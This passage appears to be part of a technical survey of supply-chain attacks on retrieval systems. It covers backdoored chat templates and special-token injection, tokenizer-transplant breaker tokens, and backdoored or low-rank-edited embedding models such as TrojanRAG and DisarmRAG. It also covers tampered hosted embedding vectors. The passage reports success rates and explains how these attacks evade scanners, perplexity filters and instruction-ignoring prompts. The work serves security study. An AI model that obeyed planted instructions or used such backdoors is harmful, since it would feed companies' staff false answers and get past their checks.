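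It is harder to judge how far the accuracy result applies to retrieval. Fogel and colleagues describe a prompt with the question but no passage. Yet the smallest model, with one billion parameters, answered 72% correctly with the original template, which is surprisingly high for a model that small answering from memory. In a retrieval application, the prompt would contain the correct passage. The model could still obey the instruction to contradict it, but an employee who opened the cited source would see the error. Neither study tested a complete retrieval application.

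The results from Wang and colleagues need to be compared with chance. Their test sets are balanced, so a model that ignores the attack still puts half the texts in the attacker's category when there are two categories, and a sixth when there are six. With the "cf" trigger, Llama 3.1 70B put 99.6% of film reviews and 99.97% of news texts in the attacker's category, but only 36% of Amazon product texts, where chance gives 17%. Mistral Small stayed at chance level on the same product texts. The share of texts put in the attacker's category exceeded 90% in 18 of the 60 combinations of open model, dataset and trigger type.

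All 30 combinations with closed models exceeded 90%. Only the supplier can edit the template of a closed model such as GPT-4o mini, so Wang and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt instead. These figures therefore show how readily a strong model follows such an instruction, not that an attacker could plant one.

Both groups conclude that models which follow instructions better are easier to attack this way. Fogel and colleagues' data support this within most model families. With the trigger, Llama's accuracy was 19% at one billion parameters and 0.2% at 70 billion. But newer models did not always do worse. Qwen3-4B answered 68% of questions correctly with the trigger, compared with 17% for the older Qwen2.5-3B. The newest general-purpose models in either study date from 2025.

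The template from Fogel and colleagues leaves the prompt unchanged when the trigger is absent, so it should not affect performance on ordinary inputs. In one test of tool use, however, all three models completed 3 to 7 percentage points fewer tasks with the dormant template than with the original. Fogel and colleagues attribute this to variation between runs, which is plausible because the prompts were identical. The design from Wang and colleagues adds text to every prompt, which can interfere with the task. Mistral Small's accuracy at spotting spam fell from 77% to 52% with the word trigger and to 57% with the sentence trigger. In the other open-model tests, accuracy fell by less than four points, and it sometimes rose.

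The permanent instruction is also easier to find, because it is in every finished prompt. But it could use triggers that a template, which compares strings, cannot easily match, such as a topic that a language model could recognise however the employee phrases the question. Wang and colleagues only tried fixed strings.

### What the scanners looked for

Hugging Face checks uploads for known malware, files that run code when loaded, and other flaws in model formats, partly with tools from Protect AI and JFrog. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several backdoored models and published the completed scan of one, a version of Phi-4. The scan showed no warnings. A template is text with ordinary conditions in it, and none of these scanners checks the instructions in that text.

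Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, five times per template, to report any malicious instructions. It flagged 5 of 40 altered templates at least once and none of the originals. The low detection rate is understandable, since "classify the sentence as positive" is a normal instruction for a company to put in a system prompt.

Comparing a template line by line with the original publisher's copy reveals the change, but it also flags every legitimate edit, and many companies customise their templates. Fogel and colleagues therefore suggest scanning for templates that combine a condition on the user's words with new system text. They concede that an attacker could disguise this combination. Hugging Face told them in June 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, maker of an application for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for the models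 they download.

Defences against prompt injection did little better in the tests of tool use. Most mark or filter text from users, web pages or documents, but the template's instruction arrives as system text. One defence cut the attack's success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

### Markers in untrusted text

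The markers that a template inserts are special tokens, which are strings with reserved numbers in the vocabulary. In models that accept images, special tokens also include placeholders, which mark where the data of an attached image or video goes in the prompt.

The audit by Yang and colleagues showed that a typed marker gets the same token ID as a real one, so an attacker can use special tokens without altering any component. If a retrieved passage contains the markers that close the user's turn and open a system turn, the model may treat the rest of the passage as instructions from the company. Earlier research that Fogel and colleagues cite found that injected prompts succeed more often when they imitate a model's role markers.

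The software that runs the model can also fail. *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, presented by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, showed that a message containing a placeholder for an attachment, but no attachment, can crash inference engines. vLLM, a widely used engine, counted the video placeholders and looked up a video for each one, so a single text message with no video stopped it. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM took two requests, one to corrupt its state and another to crash the process on the graphics processor. Ollama read memory outside the permitted range and crashed immediately.

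One instance of such a server can serve hundreds of users, so one message can interrupt the service for all of them. Ding and colleagues also list commercial platforms as affected, including Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure, though on some systems only the sender's own request failed. By the time of the talk, vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed the problem. SGLang, Ollama and the TensorRT-LLM project had not responded, and Meta classed it as users crashing their own sessions. Ding and colleagues then looked for a way to read or change other users' conversations and found none, but they tested from outside, without studying the servers' code.

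If a stored document contains a placeholder and the application passes its text on unfiltered, an unpatched server could crash every time the database returns that passage. Ding and colleagues sent their messages directly and did not test this.

The obvious remedy is to treat role markers in outside text as ordinary characters. Hugging Face's software has an option for this, but Ding and colleagues estimate that almost no open models use it and report that inference engines fail to start when it is on. Fogel and colleagues instead wrote a chat template that removes role markers from user text and labels the text as untrusted. With this template, six of seven models refused more attempts to elicit harmful answers, although those attempts did not specifically test forged markers.

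### Moving a vocabulary into another model

The remaining attack concerns teams that combine existing models. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) gives examples: averaging two models' weights, letting a small model draft text for a large one, and adding vocabulary. Models from different families have different vocabularies, so the team first does a tokenizer transplant, which copies the tokens of one model (the donor) into another (the recipient). The tool mergekit does this without training.

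Copying the strings is easy. The difficulty is that every token also needs a vector in the recipient, and the donor's vector is useless there because the two models arrange their vectors differently. The tool gets around this with the tokens that both models already have. Call their vectors a₁, a₂, … in the donor and b₁, b₂, … in the recipient. For a token that only the donor has, with vector x, the tool finds a few weights β that approximately rebuild x from the donor's shared tokens:

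x ≈ β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + βₙaₙ

It then applies the same weights to the recipient's vectors to get the new token's vector, y:

y = β₁b₁ + β₂b₂ + … + βₙbₙ

This works if the shared tokens relate to each other in much the same way in both models. Where they don't, an attacker can choose a vector that is harmless in the donor and harmful in the recipient. Liu and colleagues call the result a breaker token.

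A language model computes an internal state and scores each possible next token by the dot product of that state with the token's vector. Suppose the vectors for "large" and "big" are nearly equal in the donor model but far apart in the recipient. The attacker adds a token whose weights are 5 for "large" and −5 for "big".

| | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| "large" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "big" | (1, 0.1) | (0, 1) |
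| Breaker token | (0, −0.5) | (5, −5) |
| Typical internal state | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Score of "large" | 1 | 1 |
| Score of "big" | 1 | −1 |
| Score of the breaker token | 0 | 10 |

The two contributions almost cancel in the donor model, so the new token scores lower than both words. In the recipient model they add up, and the token scores well above both.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, search for such weights in real models. They measure the recipient's average internal state on public text and look for weights that bring y close to it, while penalising any x that would score well in the donor. The attacker then adds one string to the donor's vocabulary and one row to its table of vectors, without changing any of the donor's existing weights. The attacker can choose any string, such as an insult or a brand name.

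Their first experiment covered all 20 ordered pairs of five small models. For each pair, they counted how many of 256 answers contained the token on each of three sets of prompts, and took the highest rate. In 10 pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the recipient's answers and in no more than 5% of the donor's. The attack had little effect in other pairs; between Qwen2 0.5B and Qwen3 0.6B, for example, it failed in both directions. A single Gemma 2 donor, with a different added row for each recipient, worked against most of 13 recipients. The token's average rate exceeded 99% in eight recipients and 68% in ten, and never exceeded 3% in the donor.

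Some of these successes would matter little in practice, because the transplant itself damages the recipient. Moving Ministral 3B's vocabulary into Qwen2 0.5B without any attack raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18 to 43. With the breaker token it rose to 735, which a team would surely notice. In a pool of 65 pairs, Liu and colleagues report six where the clean transplant left a usable model and the attack still succeeded, at rates from 91% to 100%. Five of the six combine models from the same family (Gemma, Llama or Qwen), whereas the main reason for a transplant is to combine different families.

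The planted token is unlikely to be removed by accident. Merging the recipient with a clean model left the rate at or near 100%, because the clean model has no row for that token and the merge copies the recipient's row. Magikarp, a scanner for suspicious tokens, missed the breaker in all 20 small pairs.

Fine-tuning had mixed results. After fine-tuning on general instructions, Qwen2 0.5B produced the token in 3% of answers to similar instructions but in 69% of answers on SQuAD, whose prompts supply a passage and a question much as a retrieval application does. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly protects prompts like those in the training data. However, the same fine-tuning lowered Qwen3 0.6B's rate to 7% on SQuAD and below 15% on most other prompt sets, so it can also protect prompts unlike the training data.

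### Which applications are exposed

An altered chat template can reach an ordinary retrieval application if the company runs an open model itself, most easily if it uses a compressed copy of the model from an unknown third party. The supplier of a hosted model applies the template on its own servers, so an attacker would have to compromise those servers or be the supplier. The attack changes how the language model uses the retrieved passages, not which passages the database returns.

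Special-token injection has the widest reach because it needs only a way to get text into the prompt, which a stored document provides. It can also affect hosted models if the supplier doesn't filter markers. Placeholder crashes affect fewer systems, since they require a model that accepts images or video and a server without the fix.

Few retrieval developers transplant a tokenizer, so the breaker token mainly threatens teams that combine models. A company that downloads a model from one of these teams could still receive the token without knowing that a transplant took place. The published attack makes a language model generate an unwanted token. It has no direct equivalent in embedding models because they don't generate text.

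## Embedding models altered to favour chosen passages

An embedding model is trained on examples that show which texts belong together. Someone who controls those examples, or who can change the trained weights, can make the model match a particular question to a particular passage.

### Training on matching pairs

Developers train most embedding models by contrast. Each example consists of a query, a passage that answers it and several passages that don't, known as negatives. Training pulls the vectors of the matching pair together and pushes the negatives away from the query. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is usually

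L = −log [ exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(q, pⱼ)/τ) ]

Here, s is the similarity of two vectors, q is the query and p⁺ is the matching passage. The sum runs over the matching passage and all the negatives. The temperature τ is a small constant that exaggerates differences in similarity. The fraction is the matching passage's share of the total, so the loss approaches zero when that passage scores far above the negatives.

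The formula does not test whether p⁺ answers q. Suppose a malicious trainer adds false pairs to the training data of the handbook assistant's embedding model. Each pair matches a question about leave, with the meaningless string "cf" added, to a planted passage that gives the wrong number of days. The table shows how strongly one training example raises (+) or lowers (−) each similarity when τ is 0.1, assuming the model already ranks the passages correctly.

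| Passage | Similarity to the question | Share of the total | Force in an honest pair | Force in a false pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule | 0.8 | 99.1% | +0.09 | −9.9 |
| Planted passage | 0.3 | 0.7% | −0.07 | +9.9 |
| Canteen hours | 0.2 | 0.2% | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The false pair acts about a hundred times more strongly than the honest one, because the model already gets the honest one right and has little left to learn from it. This helps explain why a small number of false pairs can be enough. They all contain "cf", so a model that reacts to "cf" reduces its loss on all of them, while the honest pairs keep its behaviour on ordinary questions in place. (Early in training, when the model still gets everything wrong, honest pairs pull hard too.)

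### Backdoors with triggers

An attacker can plant a backdoor even when every training question is paired with a correct passage. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, inserted grammar errors, modelled on those in student essays, into both the question and its passage in 20% of a retriever's training examples. The model learned to match texts that contain errors with each other. The researchers then put errors into 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the collection. At least one of these passages appeared in the top five results for 9 to 52% of questions with errors, depending on the dataset, and for at most 1.5% of questions without errors.

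This attacker only contributes data, and users trigger the backdoor by accident. Success also depends on how the victim picks negatives, which the attacker can't control. On one set of questions, the top-five rate was 3% when the negatives were passages from other examples in the same batch, but 60% when they were all "hard negatives", wrong passages that closely resemble the question. Long and colleagues explain that a batch includes other doctored passages, so training pushes some error-ridden texts apart, whereas hard negatives are nearly all clean, which makes errors a reliable sign of a match. Training only on hard negatives also made the backdoor easier to notice, since 14% of error-free questions then retrieved a doctored passage. The experiment measured how often the attacker's text was retrieved, but didn't test how often users would get a wrong answer as a result.

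In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained the embedding model on false pairs and also examined the attack's effect on the final answer. Each pair matched a question containing a trigger with a passage that a language model had written to support the attacker's answer. The triggers included rare strings such as "cf", which only an attacker would type, and ordinary phrases such as "Can you tell me?", which anyone might use. One model could hold several backdoors, and a single trigger could lead every "who" question to the same name.

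With the rare strings as triggers, four language models of the time gave the planted answer word for word on 77% to 90% of triggered questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries. Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes the retriever and its documents as a ready-made package, so the victim installs the planted passages along with the retriever.

Other researchers changed what sets off the backdoor. According to *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), Clop and Teglia (2024) tied all questions about a chosen topic to one fixed document containing a prompt injection. Li and colleagues describe backdoors with the trigger in the passage, where adding a rare word to a malicious text moves the text's vector to a place the attacker chose in advance.

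*Backdoor in the Loop* describes an attack on agentic search, in which a language model writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. The attacker does not need to plant a passage, because the false training pairs match questions containing a trigger with irrelevant passages already in the collection. These pairs made up 9.1% of about 30,000 training examples, and the triggers were "author", "how" and "##". With a backdoored model, a trigger lowered F1, here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 19 to 31 points. Without a trigger, F1 was within two points of the original model's.

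This gives the attacker weaker control, because they can hide the evidence and spoil the answer but can't dictate a new one. Xu, Hua and Xiao also trained a version that keeps one existing document in the results throughout a search, which would suit an attacker who knows the collection contains something useful, such as a superseded policy. An attacker who wants a specific false answer usually still has to plant it.

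### Language models that doubt what they read

A planted answer works only if the language model believes it. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *DisarmRAG*, which a security conference is due to publish in November 2026, tested how often it does. They ran five text-poisoning attacks on Natural Questions against five language models and varied the system prompt. The variations came from three instructions that developers commonly use: keep the answer short, check the passages for false information, and use real-world knowledge. Averaged over all attacks and models, their full results work out as follows:

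| Instruction added to the prompt | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Keep the answer short | 74% |
| None | 56% |
| Use real-world knowledge | 35% |
| Check the passages | 33% |
| Check the passages and use real-world knowledge | 23% |

Dai and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 82.3% to 22.3%, but their data don't quite support that comparison. The 82.3% matches the average for the three strongest attacks, which fell to 26.1%, while the average for all five attacks fell from 73.6% to 22.9%. The baseline prompt also favours the attacker because it tells the model to be brief, which leaves little room to object. Measured from a prompt with no added instruction, success fell from 56% to 23%, which is still a large effect for two sentences that a developer can easily add.

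The effect may be smaller in the applications where retrieval is most useful. Natural Questions covers public facts, which a language model can compare with what it learned in training. No model has learned how many days of leave a particular company lets its staff carry over. The handbook assistant could detect that two passages disagree, but it could not use its real-world knowledge to decide which one to trust. Dai and colleagues tested no private documents, so text poisoning might succeed more often with those than it did in their tests.

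### Why the attack moved to the model

An attacker can try to overcome these checks by planting a document that instructs the language model to trust the passages. But the search won't fetch that document, because it has nothing to do with leave or any other subject that people ask about.

Dai and colleagues compared three earlier methods that try to get the attacker's instruction retrieved by changing the text. HotFlip, which swaps individual tokens to raise similarity, got the instruction into the top five results for 34% of questions. A method that aims for readable text succeeded for 15%. GASLITE, from *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, reached 100%, but its output was gibberish. A simple filter can remove it because its perplexity was 2,818, compared with 35 for normal text.

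If the attacker alters the embedding model instead, the instruction can stay in plain English, because the altered model gives it a vector close to the target question's.

### A small change to the weights

Ordinary retraining on false pairs tends to shift the whole vector space, which damages normal searches. *DisarmRAG* makes a smaller change. Write W for one of the model's weight matrices, with m rows and n columns. The edit replaces W with W + ΔW, where

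ΔW = UVᵀ

U has m rows, V has n rows, and both have only r columns, with r far smaller than m or n. This is called a low-rank edit. In the simplest case r is 1, so U and V are single columns u and v, and the layer turns an input x into

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(v·x)

The added term depends on how far x points along v. If v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 2), the input (1, 0) gains (0, 2) and the input (0, 1) gains nothing. An attacker therefore wants a v that lines up with the texts they want to affect and is perpendicular to all others.

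In a real model few inputs lie exactly at right angles to v, so Dai and colleagues train a second network, the editor, to find good values. The editor receives the gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to bring the target question and the planted instruction together, and turns it into U and V. Its loss has two parts:

L = L_contrast + λ L_keep

The contrast part works like ordinary training. It pulls the target question and the planted instruction together, and pushes each of them away from harmless texts. The other part keeps questions where they were:

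L_keep = (1 − s(q, q′)) + (1 − s(n, n′))

Here q and q′ are the target question's vectors before and after the edit, n and n′ are those of another question, and λ sets how much this part counts. Since the questions' vectors have to stay fixed, the edit has to move the instruction's vector. In the two-dimensional picture from the start, the employee's question stays at 0° while the instruction moves from, say, 80° to close to 0°. Ordinary users don't depend on the instruction's vector, so moving it doesn't affect them.

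The edit is hard to notice mainly because of L_keep. When Dai and colleagues included it, the share of relevant passages among the first 100 results fell by about one point on Natural Questions. When they left it out, the share fell by 67 points, which shows that a low-rank edit can still severely damage the model.

A separate search finds the wording of the instruction. It uses a pool of attackers' prompts, written to make a language model trust the passages, and a pool of defenders' prompts, written to make it check them. Over three rounds, software rewords and recombines the prompts, tests the attackers' prompts against the defenders', and keeps the most successful from each pool. The winning instruction has beaten many defenders' prompts, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one a company uses.

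### Results on six language models

The main experiment used 100 questions from each of three datasets. For each question, Dai and colleagues edited the embedding model (Contriever, an open model from 2022), planted the instruction and several misleading passages, and retrieved five passages. In the attacker's ideal case, these are the instruction and four misleading passages, so the right passage never reaches the language model. The system prompt was the most effective checking prompt from the search. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's claim and not the correct one.

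The text-poisoning columns show results for the best of three attacks, none of which planted an instruction. MS MARCO is a set of real Bing search queries.

| Language model | Natural Questions: text poisoning | Natural Questions: altered model | MS MARCO: text poisoning | MS MARCO: altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 94% | 43% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 95% | 35% | 82% |
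| QwQ | 31% | 93% | 35% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22% | 91% | 23% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 82% | 30% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 32% | 80% | 38% | 73% |

The gap between 48% and 94% on GPT-4o mini overstates the effect of altering the model, because the attack that altered the model also planted an instruction and the other attack did not. When GASLITE delivered the instruction and nobody filtered the text, the attack succeeded 83% of the time, so an attacker can get most of the improvement by planting text alone. Altering the model matters more when the company screens its documents. With a perplexity filter, GASLITE's success rate fell to 35%, while the altered model's stayed at 94%.

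A common defence against planted instructions is to tell the language model to treat passages as reference material and ignore any instructions in them. Adding this to the prompt made little difference to this attack, which still succeeded 90 to 94% of the time on the four models tested.

In the main experiment, each model was edited for a single target question, and the 94% success rate comes from 100 such edits. An attacker who publishes a model would probably want more targets. With 25 target questions in one model, success on Natural Questions dropped to 78%. Training the editor took about six minutes for one question and more than four hours for 25, but applying the edit took under three seconds in both cases.

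The attack also weakens when the application fetches more passages. When the application fetched twice as many passages as there were misleading ones, the attack's success rate stayed above 70% on GPT-4o mini but fell to 60% on Qwen2.5-Max.

### How much ordinary searches suffer

Dai and colleagues report that the edited model performs within 1% of the original on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests from many fields. This is roughly right for Contriever with one target question. Over 13 datasets, its average loss on NDCG, a standard score that rewards ranking relevant passages near the top, was about 0.4 points, and its largest loss was 1.5. With 25 targets, some measures fell by three to five points. GTE, the most recent embedding model they tested, lost between 2.3 and 3.5 points from a single edit, so the small loss on Contriever may not carry over to newer models.

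Plain retraining is easier to detect. Dai and colleagues rebuilt TrojanRAG's method, and its best version succeeded 65% of the time under the same checking prompts. That version raised the ranking score by seven points on Natural Questions, which it had trained on, and lowered it by four on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several passages. Directly training the model to match target questions with the instruction came closer to the low-rank edit's success rate, at 85%, but lowered the HotpotQA score by 22 points. The low-rank edit's main advantage over direct training is that it harms ranking less.

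Even a loss of several points on general tests might not look suspicious to someone downloading the model. Models adapted to a language or an industry normally score differently from the original, and people accept some loss in exchange for better results in their own field.

### What the detection tests found

Most of the defences tried in *DisarmRAG* examine the question or the retrieved text. The table gives the attack's success against GPT-4o mini, on Natural Questions except where noted.

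| Defence | Success of the attack |
|---|---|
| None beyond the checking prompt | 94% |
| Rephrase the question before searching | 83% |
| Combine vector search with keyword search, weighted 70 to 30 | 90% |
| Remove passages with unusual statistics | 89% |
| TrustRAG, a filter that groups the retrieved passages and drops suspicious ones (average of three datasets) | 22% |
| TrustRAG, after the attacker rewrote the instruction (average of three datasets) | 72% |

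TrustRAG worked well until the attacker adapted to it, and Dai and colleagues describe their adaptation as tentative. An attacker who publishes a model can't easily adapt to a filter that an unknown customer chooses later. The 22% figure may therefore be more realistic for a company whose filter the attacker didn't expect.

Dai and colleagues tested rerankers only briefly. Before any tampering, a reranker gave the planted instruction an average relevance score of 0.000 across 50 of the target questions, so an unmodified reranker would probably push the instruction to the bottom of the list. They then edited the reranker too, which raised the score to 0.999, and they point out that rerankers come through the same supply chain. But if a company gets its reranker from a different supplier, the attacker has to compromise both suppliers. The misleading passages would still get past an unmodified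 reranker because they are on the right subject, so an attacker who can't compromise the reranker is left with ordinary text poisoning.

The remaining test was for changes in the weights. Some backdoors leave a mark in a matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The edited and original matrices had almost identical singular values, so even a defender who knew which layers to examine would have seen little difference. However, this test compared the edited model with the clean one, and anyone who has both can compare the files directly. The result matters more when the altered model is presented as a new variant, because its weights should then differ from the original's. Dai and colleagues also argue that a defender couldn't work backwards to the trigger, because it consists of a few particular questions, but they report no experiment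 on this.

### Getting the model and the passages into one application

The attacker has to get a company to adopt the altered model and load the planted documents. *DisarmRAG* uses figures from Hugging Face to argue that the first is plausible. The popular embedding model bge-m3 has over 355 fine-tuned variants and 67 quantised ones, most of them by third parties. A Korean version has about 85,000 downloads and a Spanish legal version about 76,000. Unlike the overall usage figures that Holmes cites for tokenizers, these suggest that developers choose third-party versions when they need a model for a particular language or field.

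But successful variants are a poor guide to how a new one will do. One of the quantised copies on the same list has only 75 downloads. Dai and colleagues report no real case of such an attack, and neither do the studies of altered tokenizers.

Loading the documents is harder to arrange from a distance, because the attack needs a known question and a collection that accepts the attacker's text, and the publisher of a model doesn't know who will download it. An assistant that indexes public web pages and answers common questions meets both conditions. The handbook assistant meets neither, unless the attacker is an employee or can send documents that the company files automatically. An insider might find it simpler to poison the text without altering the model.

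The attack on agentic search by Xu, Hua and Xiao avoids this problem and is the more realistic threat to a curated collection. They give official technical documentation as an example of something an attacker can read but not change. However, its damage is less specific, and a company whose system gives bad answers whenever a question contains "how" would probably notice. A rarer trigger would attract less attention but do less harm.

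### Replacing or retraining the model

Switching to an unrelated embedding model should undo the effect of the edit. Vectors from different models aren't comparable, so the company has to embed all its documents again, and the new model wasn't altered to put the planted instruction next to the target question. The misleading passages stay in the collection and their wording still matches the question, so the company also has to remove them.

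Replacing an altered model without rebuilding the index could leave the attack in place. Suppose a company learns that its variant of Contriever is altered and goes back to the original. The edit barely changed the questions' vectors, so the old index would still work without being rebuilt. But it would also still contain the instruction's displaced vector, and questions embedded by the clean model would probably land near it. Dai and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their use of a loss that keeps the questions' vectors nearly unchanged. For the same reason, a company that uses the altered model only to embed new questions, and keeps an index built with the clean one, should be largely safe. Dai and colleagues suggest that an attacker could upload new versions of the model to change the target questions over time. This would work only on customers who embed their documents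 again after each update.

The effect of further fine-tuning is also unknown. A company's own training pairs are unlikely to include the planted instruction, so training on them would not directly move its vector. Training with hard negatives could, because developers often find these by searching the collection for the highest-ranking wrong passages, and for a target question this search would return the instruction. Training would then push the instruction's vector away from the question's, and a developer who looked at the list might wonder why the instruction was there. Hard negatives made the backdoor from Long and colleagues stronger because the matching passages in training were doctored and the negatives were clean, whereas here the planted text would itself be a negative.

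*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor in the model that writes the answers survived clean fine-tuning. Results from language models are only a loose guide to embedding models, because language models learn to predict text, whereas embedding models learn distances. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on *DisarmRAG*.

### Older models in the tests

The six language models tested in *DisarmRAG* date from 2024 and 2025, and suppliers have since replaced most of them with much stronger ones. The results are mixed on whether newer models resist the attack better. On Natural Questions, misleading passages alone succeeded 22% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, one of the newest models, which was the lowest rate of the six. Adding the planted instruction raised its rate to 91%, about the same as for the others. On MS MARCO, the attack succeeded against it in 69%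 of cases, again the lowest rate.

Newer models might be better at distinguishing a company's instructions from text in a document, since suppliers train them against prompt injection. But they might also follow a planted instruction more faithfully, as larger models tended to do with altered chat templates. The published results don't show which effect is larger. The 94% figure was measured on GPT-4o mini, which some companies may still run because it is cheap. It is therefore a weak basis for estimating how the leading models of late 2026 would respond. The retrieval half of the attack doesn't depend on the language model.

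## Hosted embedding services and the software that relays their calls

A company that uses a hosted embedding service sees only the vectors the service returns, so it cannot check for an altered model by comparing the files with the original publisher's copy, as it could with a downloaded model. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the service has to decrypt it before embedding it, so its operator can read every passage and question.

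The operator of a hosted embedding service, or an intruder with the same access, can change the embeddings before the service returns them. Either could also install a backdoored model behind the service, but the attack doesn't require one.

### Altering the question's vector

In the two-dimensional example, the question is at 0°, passage A (the right rule) at +10° and passage B (the contractors' rule) at −15°. Suppose the service turns the question's vector 3° towards B before returning it.

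| Passage | Angle from the honest question | Cosine | Angle from the turned question | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right passage | 10° | 0.985 | 13° | 0.974 |
| B, competitor | 15° | 0.966 | 12° | 0.978 |
| C, unrelated | 60° | 0.5 | 63° | 0.454 |

B now ranks first. Every stored vector is correct, so inspecting the database will reveal nothing wrong. The altered question has a cosine similarity of 0.9986 with the original.

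A turn of just over 2.5°, half the angular margin, would have been enough, because it moves the question away from A and towards B at the same time. This works so well only because A and B lie on opposite sides of the question. In general, suppose A is at an angle α from the question, B is at a larger angle β, and the two passages are γ apart. The smallest turn θ that makes them tie satisfies

sin θ = (cos α − cos β) / (2 sin(γ/2))

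If passage A is 10° from the question, passage B is 15° from it, and the two passages are 25° apart, θ is 2.5°. If the passages are 40° and 45° from the question and 40° apart, the margin is still 5° but θ is 4.9°. If A is at +10° and B is directly behind it at +15°, the question has to move 12.5°, to the midpoint between them.

The attacker has to know roughly where B's vector is. A service that embedded the handbook has already received B's text and could have kept its vector. An intruder who gained access later could guess how a contractors' rule is worded and embed the guess. Alternatively, the attacker could add "for contractors" to the question and embed the longer text, which doesn't require knowing B's vector.

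Altering a question's vector leaves little evidence, because the vector disappears after the search unless the application logs it. The effect ends when somebody repairs the service. As with an altered stored vector, the attack does less damage if the application fetches several passages.

### Altering a passage's vector

While the company is loading its handbook, the service can return a wrong vector for a single passage, and the database will keep it. Suppose an intruder makes the service turn A 6° away from the question, to +16°, and the provider removes the intruder a month later. The service now returns the correct vector for the employee's question, at 0°, but the database still has A at 16° and B at 15°, so B will rank above A until the company embeds A again.

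The attacker has to do this before anyone asks the question, but the likely questions are easy to guess from a passage about carrying over leave. An attacker who couldn't guess them would need a larger turn. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction of the question, so a random turn of φ lowers A's cosine from cos 10° to about cos 10° × cos φ. For this to fall below B's cos 15°, φ has to exceed about 11°.

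A provider that discloses a break-in can tell customers which dates the break-in affected. The customers then have to re-embed everything they embedded on those dates, which is much easier if their databases record when they obtained each vector.

### Choosing whom to mislead

An embedding service can identify the customer from the access key and the topic from the text, so it could alter vectors for only one company or subject. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on software that relays calls to language models, describes attacks that are possible when a relay can read the traffic, including some that wait for a trigger. An embedding service can also read the text it receives, so it could wait for a trigger in the same way.

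A customer could open a second account under another name and send the same passage through both. If the vectors differ by more than numerical noise, somebody may be targeting the first account. The comparison would miss tampering triggered by a passage's topic, because that would affect both accounts equally. Recomputing the vector on an independent copy of the model is a stronger check, but it requires an open model, so it can't be done for OpenAI's closed embedding models.

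### When a provider retires a model

Providers also change their services for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 16 first-generation embedding models that the company shut down on 4 January 2024, six months after announcing the shutdown. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. The page lists upcoming shutdowns through January 2027, and none involves an embedding model.

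Shutdown notices can be confusing. After OpenAI announced a large batch of shutdowns in 2026, a post on its developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, included a correction saying that text-embedding-3-small was not one of the affected models. One user wrote that the error had gone out by email and argued that embedding models should get a year's notice.

Google has retired embedding models more often. Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives these earliest shutdown dates for its Gemini service:

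| Model | Released | Earliest shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| embedding-001 | April 2024 | 30 October 2025 |
| text-embedding-004 | April 2024 | 14 January 2026 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | July 2025 | 14 July 2026 |

In *What is the retirement date for text-embedding-004 model?*, a customer reports that Google sent an email advising a move to gemini-embedding-001 by the end of October 2025. A company that waited until the deadline could have had to embed all its data again less than nine months later. The customer also found no retirement date on the lifecycle page for Google's cloud platform. Google Cloud has since listed 1 April 2027 as the retirement date for text-embedding-004, more than a year after the model's retirement date on the Gemini service.

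A shutdown is at least easy to notice. In *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), a developer reports getting "not found" errors from the two older models. But a shutdown disables a whole index at once, because the company needs the old model to embed new questions. If the model was closed, nobody outside the provider can recompute the old vectors to check them.

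### Old and new vectors in one index

A company that switches models without re-embedding its documents may get no error message. Google's *Embeddings* states that vectors from gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible and that customers who upgrade must re-embed all their data. Both models return 3,072 numbers by default, as does OpenAI's larger model, so a database that checks only the length will accept any mixture of the three.

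The cosine of two unrelated vectors in n dimensions is usually close to 0, with a typical size of 1/√n, or about 0.018 for 3,072 dimensions. If the new model embeds the question and the old model embedded all the passages, the ranking is therefore close to random. The database still returns k passages because it selects the nearest vectors, however far away they are.

A half-finished switch causes a different problem, because the search results then depend more on a passage's age than on its subject. Suppose the company has embedded only its recent passages with the new model. If vectors were spread evenly, the highest cosine between the question and any of 10,000 old passages would be about 0.07, and most of the new passages would probably score higher. An employee who asks about leave might get last month's notice about parking and never see the older leave rule. Real models don't spread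 their vectors evenly, so the old passages could instead all rank above the new ones.

Given a list of strings, Google's older embedding model returns a vector for each, while the newer one combines them into a single vector unless the developer separates them. A developer who changes only the model's name could therefore get one vector for a hundred passages. The older model also takes the purpose of a text, such as question or document, as a setting, whereas the newer one requires the developer to write it into the text.

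Providers could also change a model and keep its name. Many of OpenAI's language models have a date in their names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but text-embedding-3-small has none, and Google lists a single stable version of gemini-embedding-2. None of this documentation records a silent change to an embedding model. Customers would have to compare vectors to detect one.

### Relays between the application and the service

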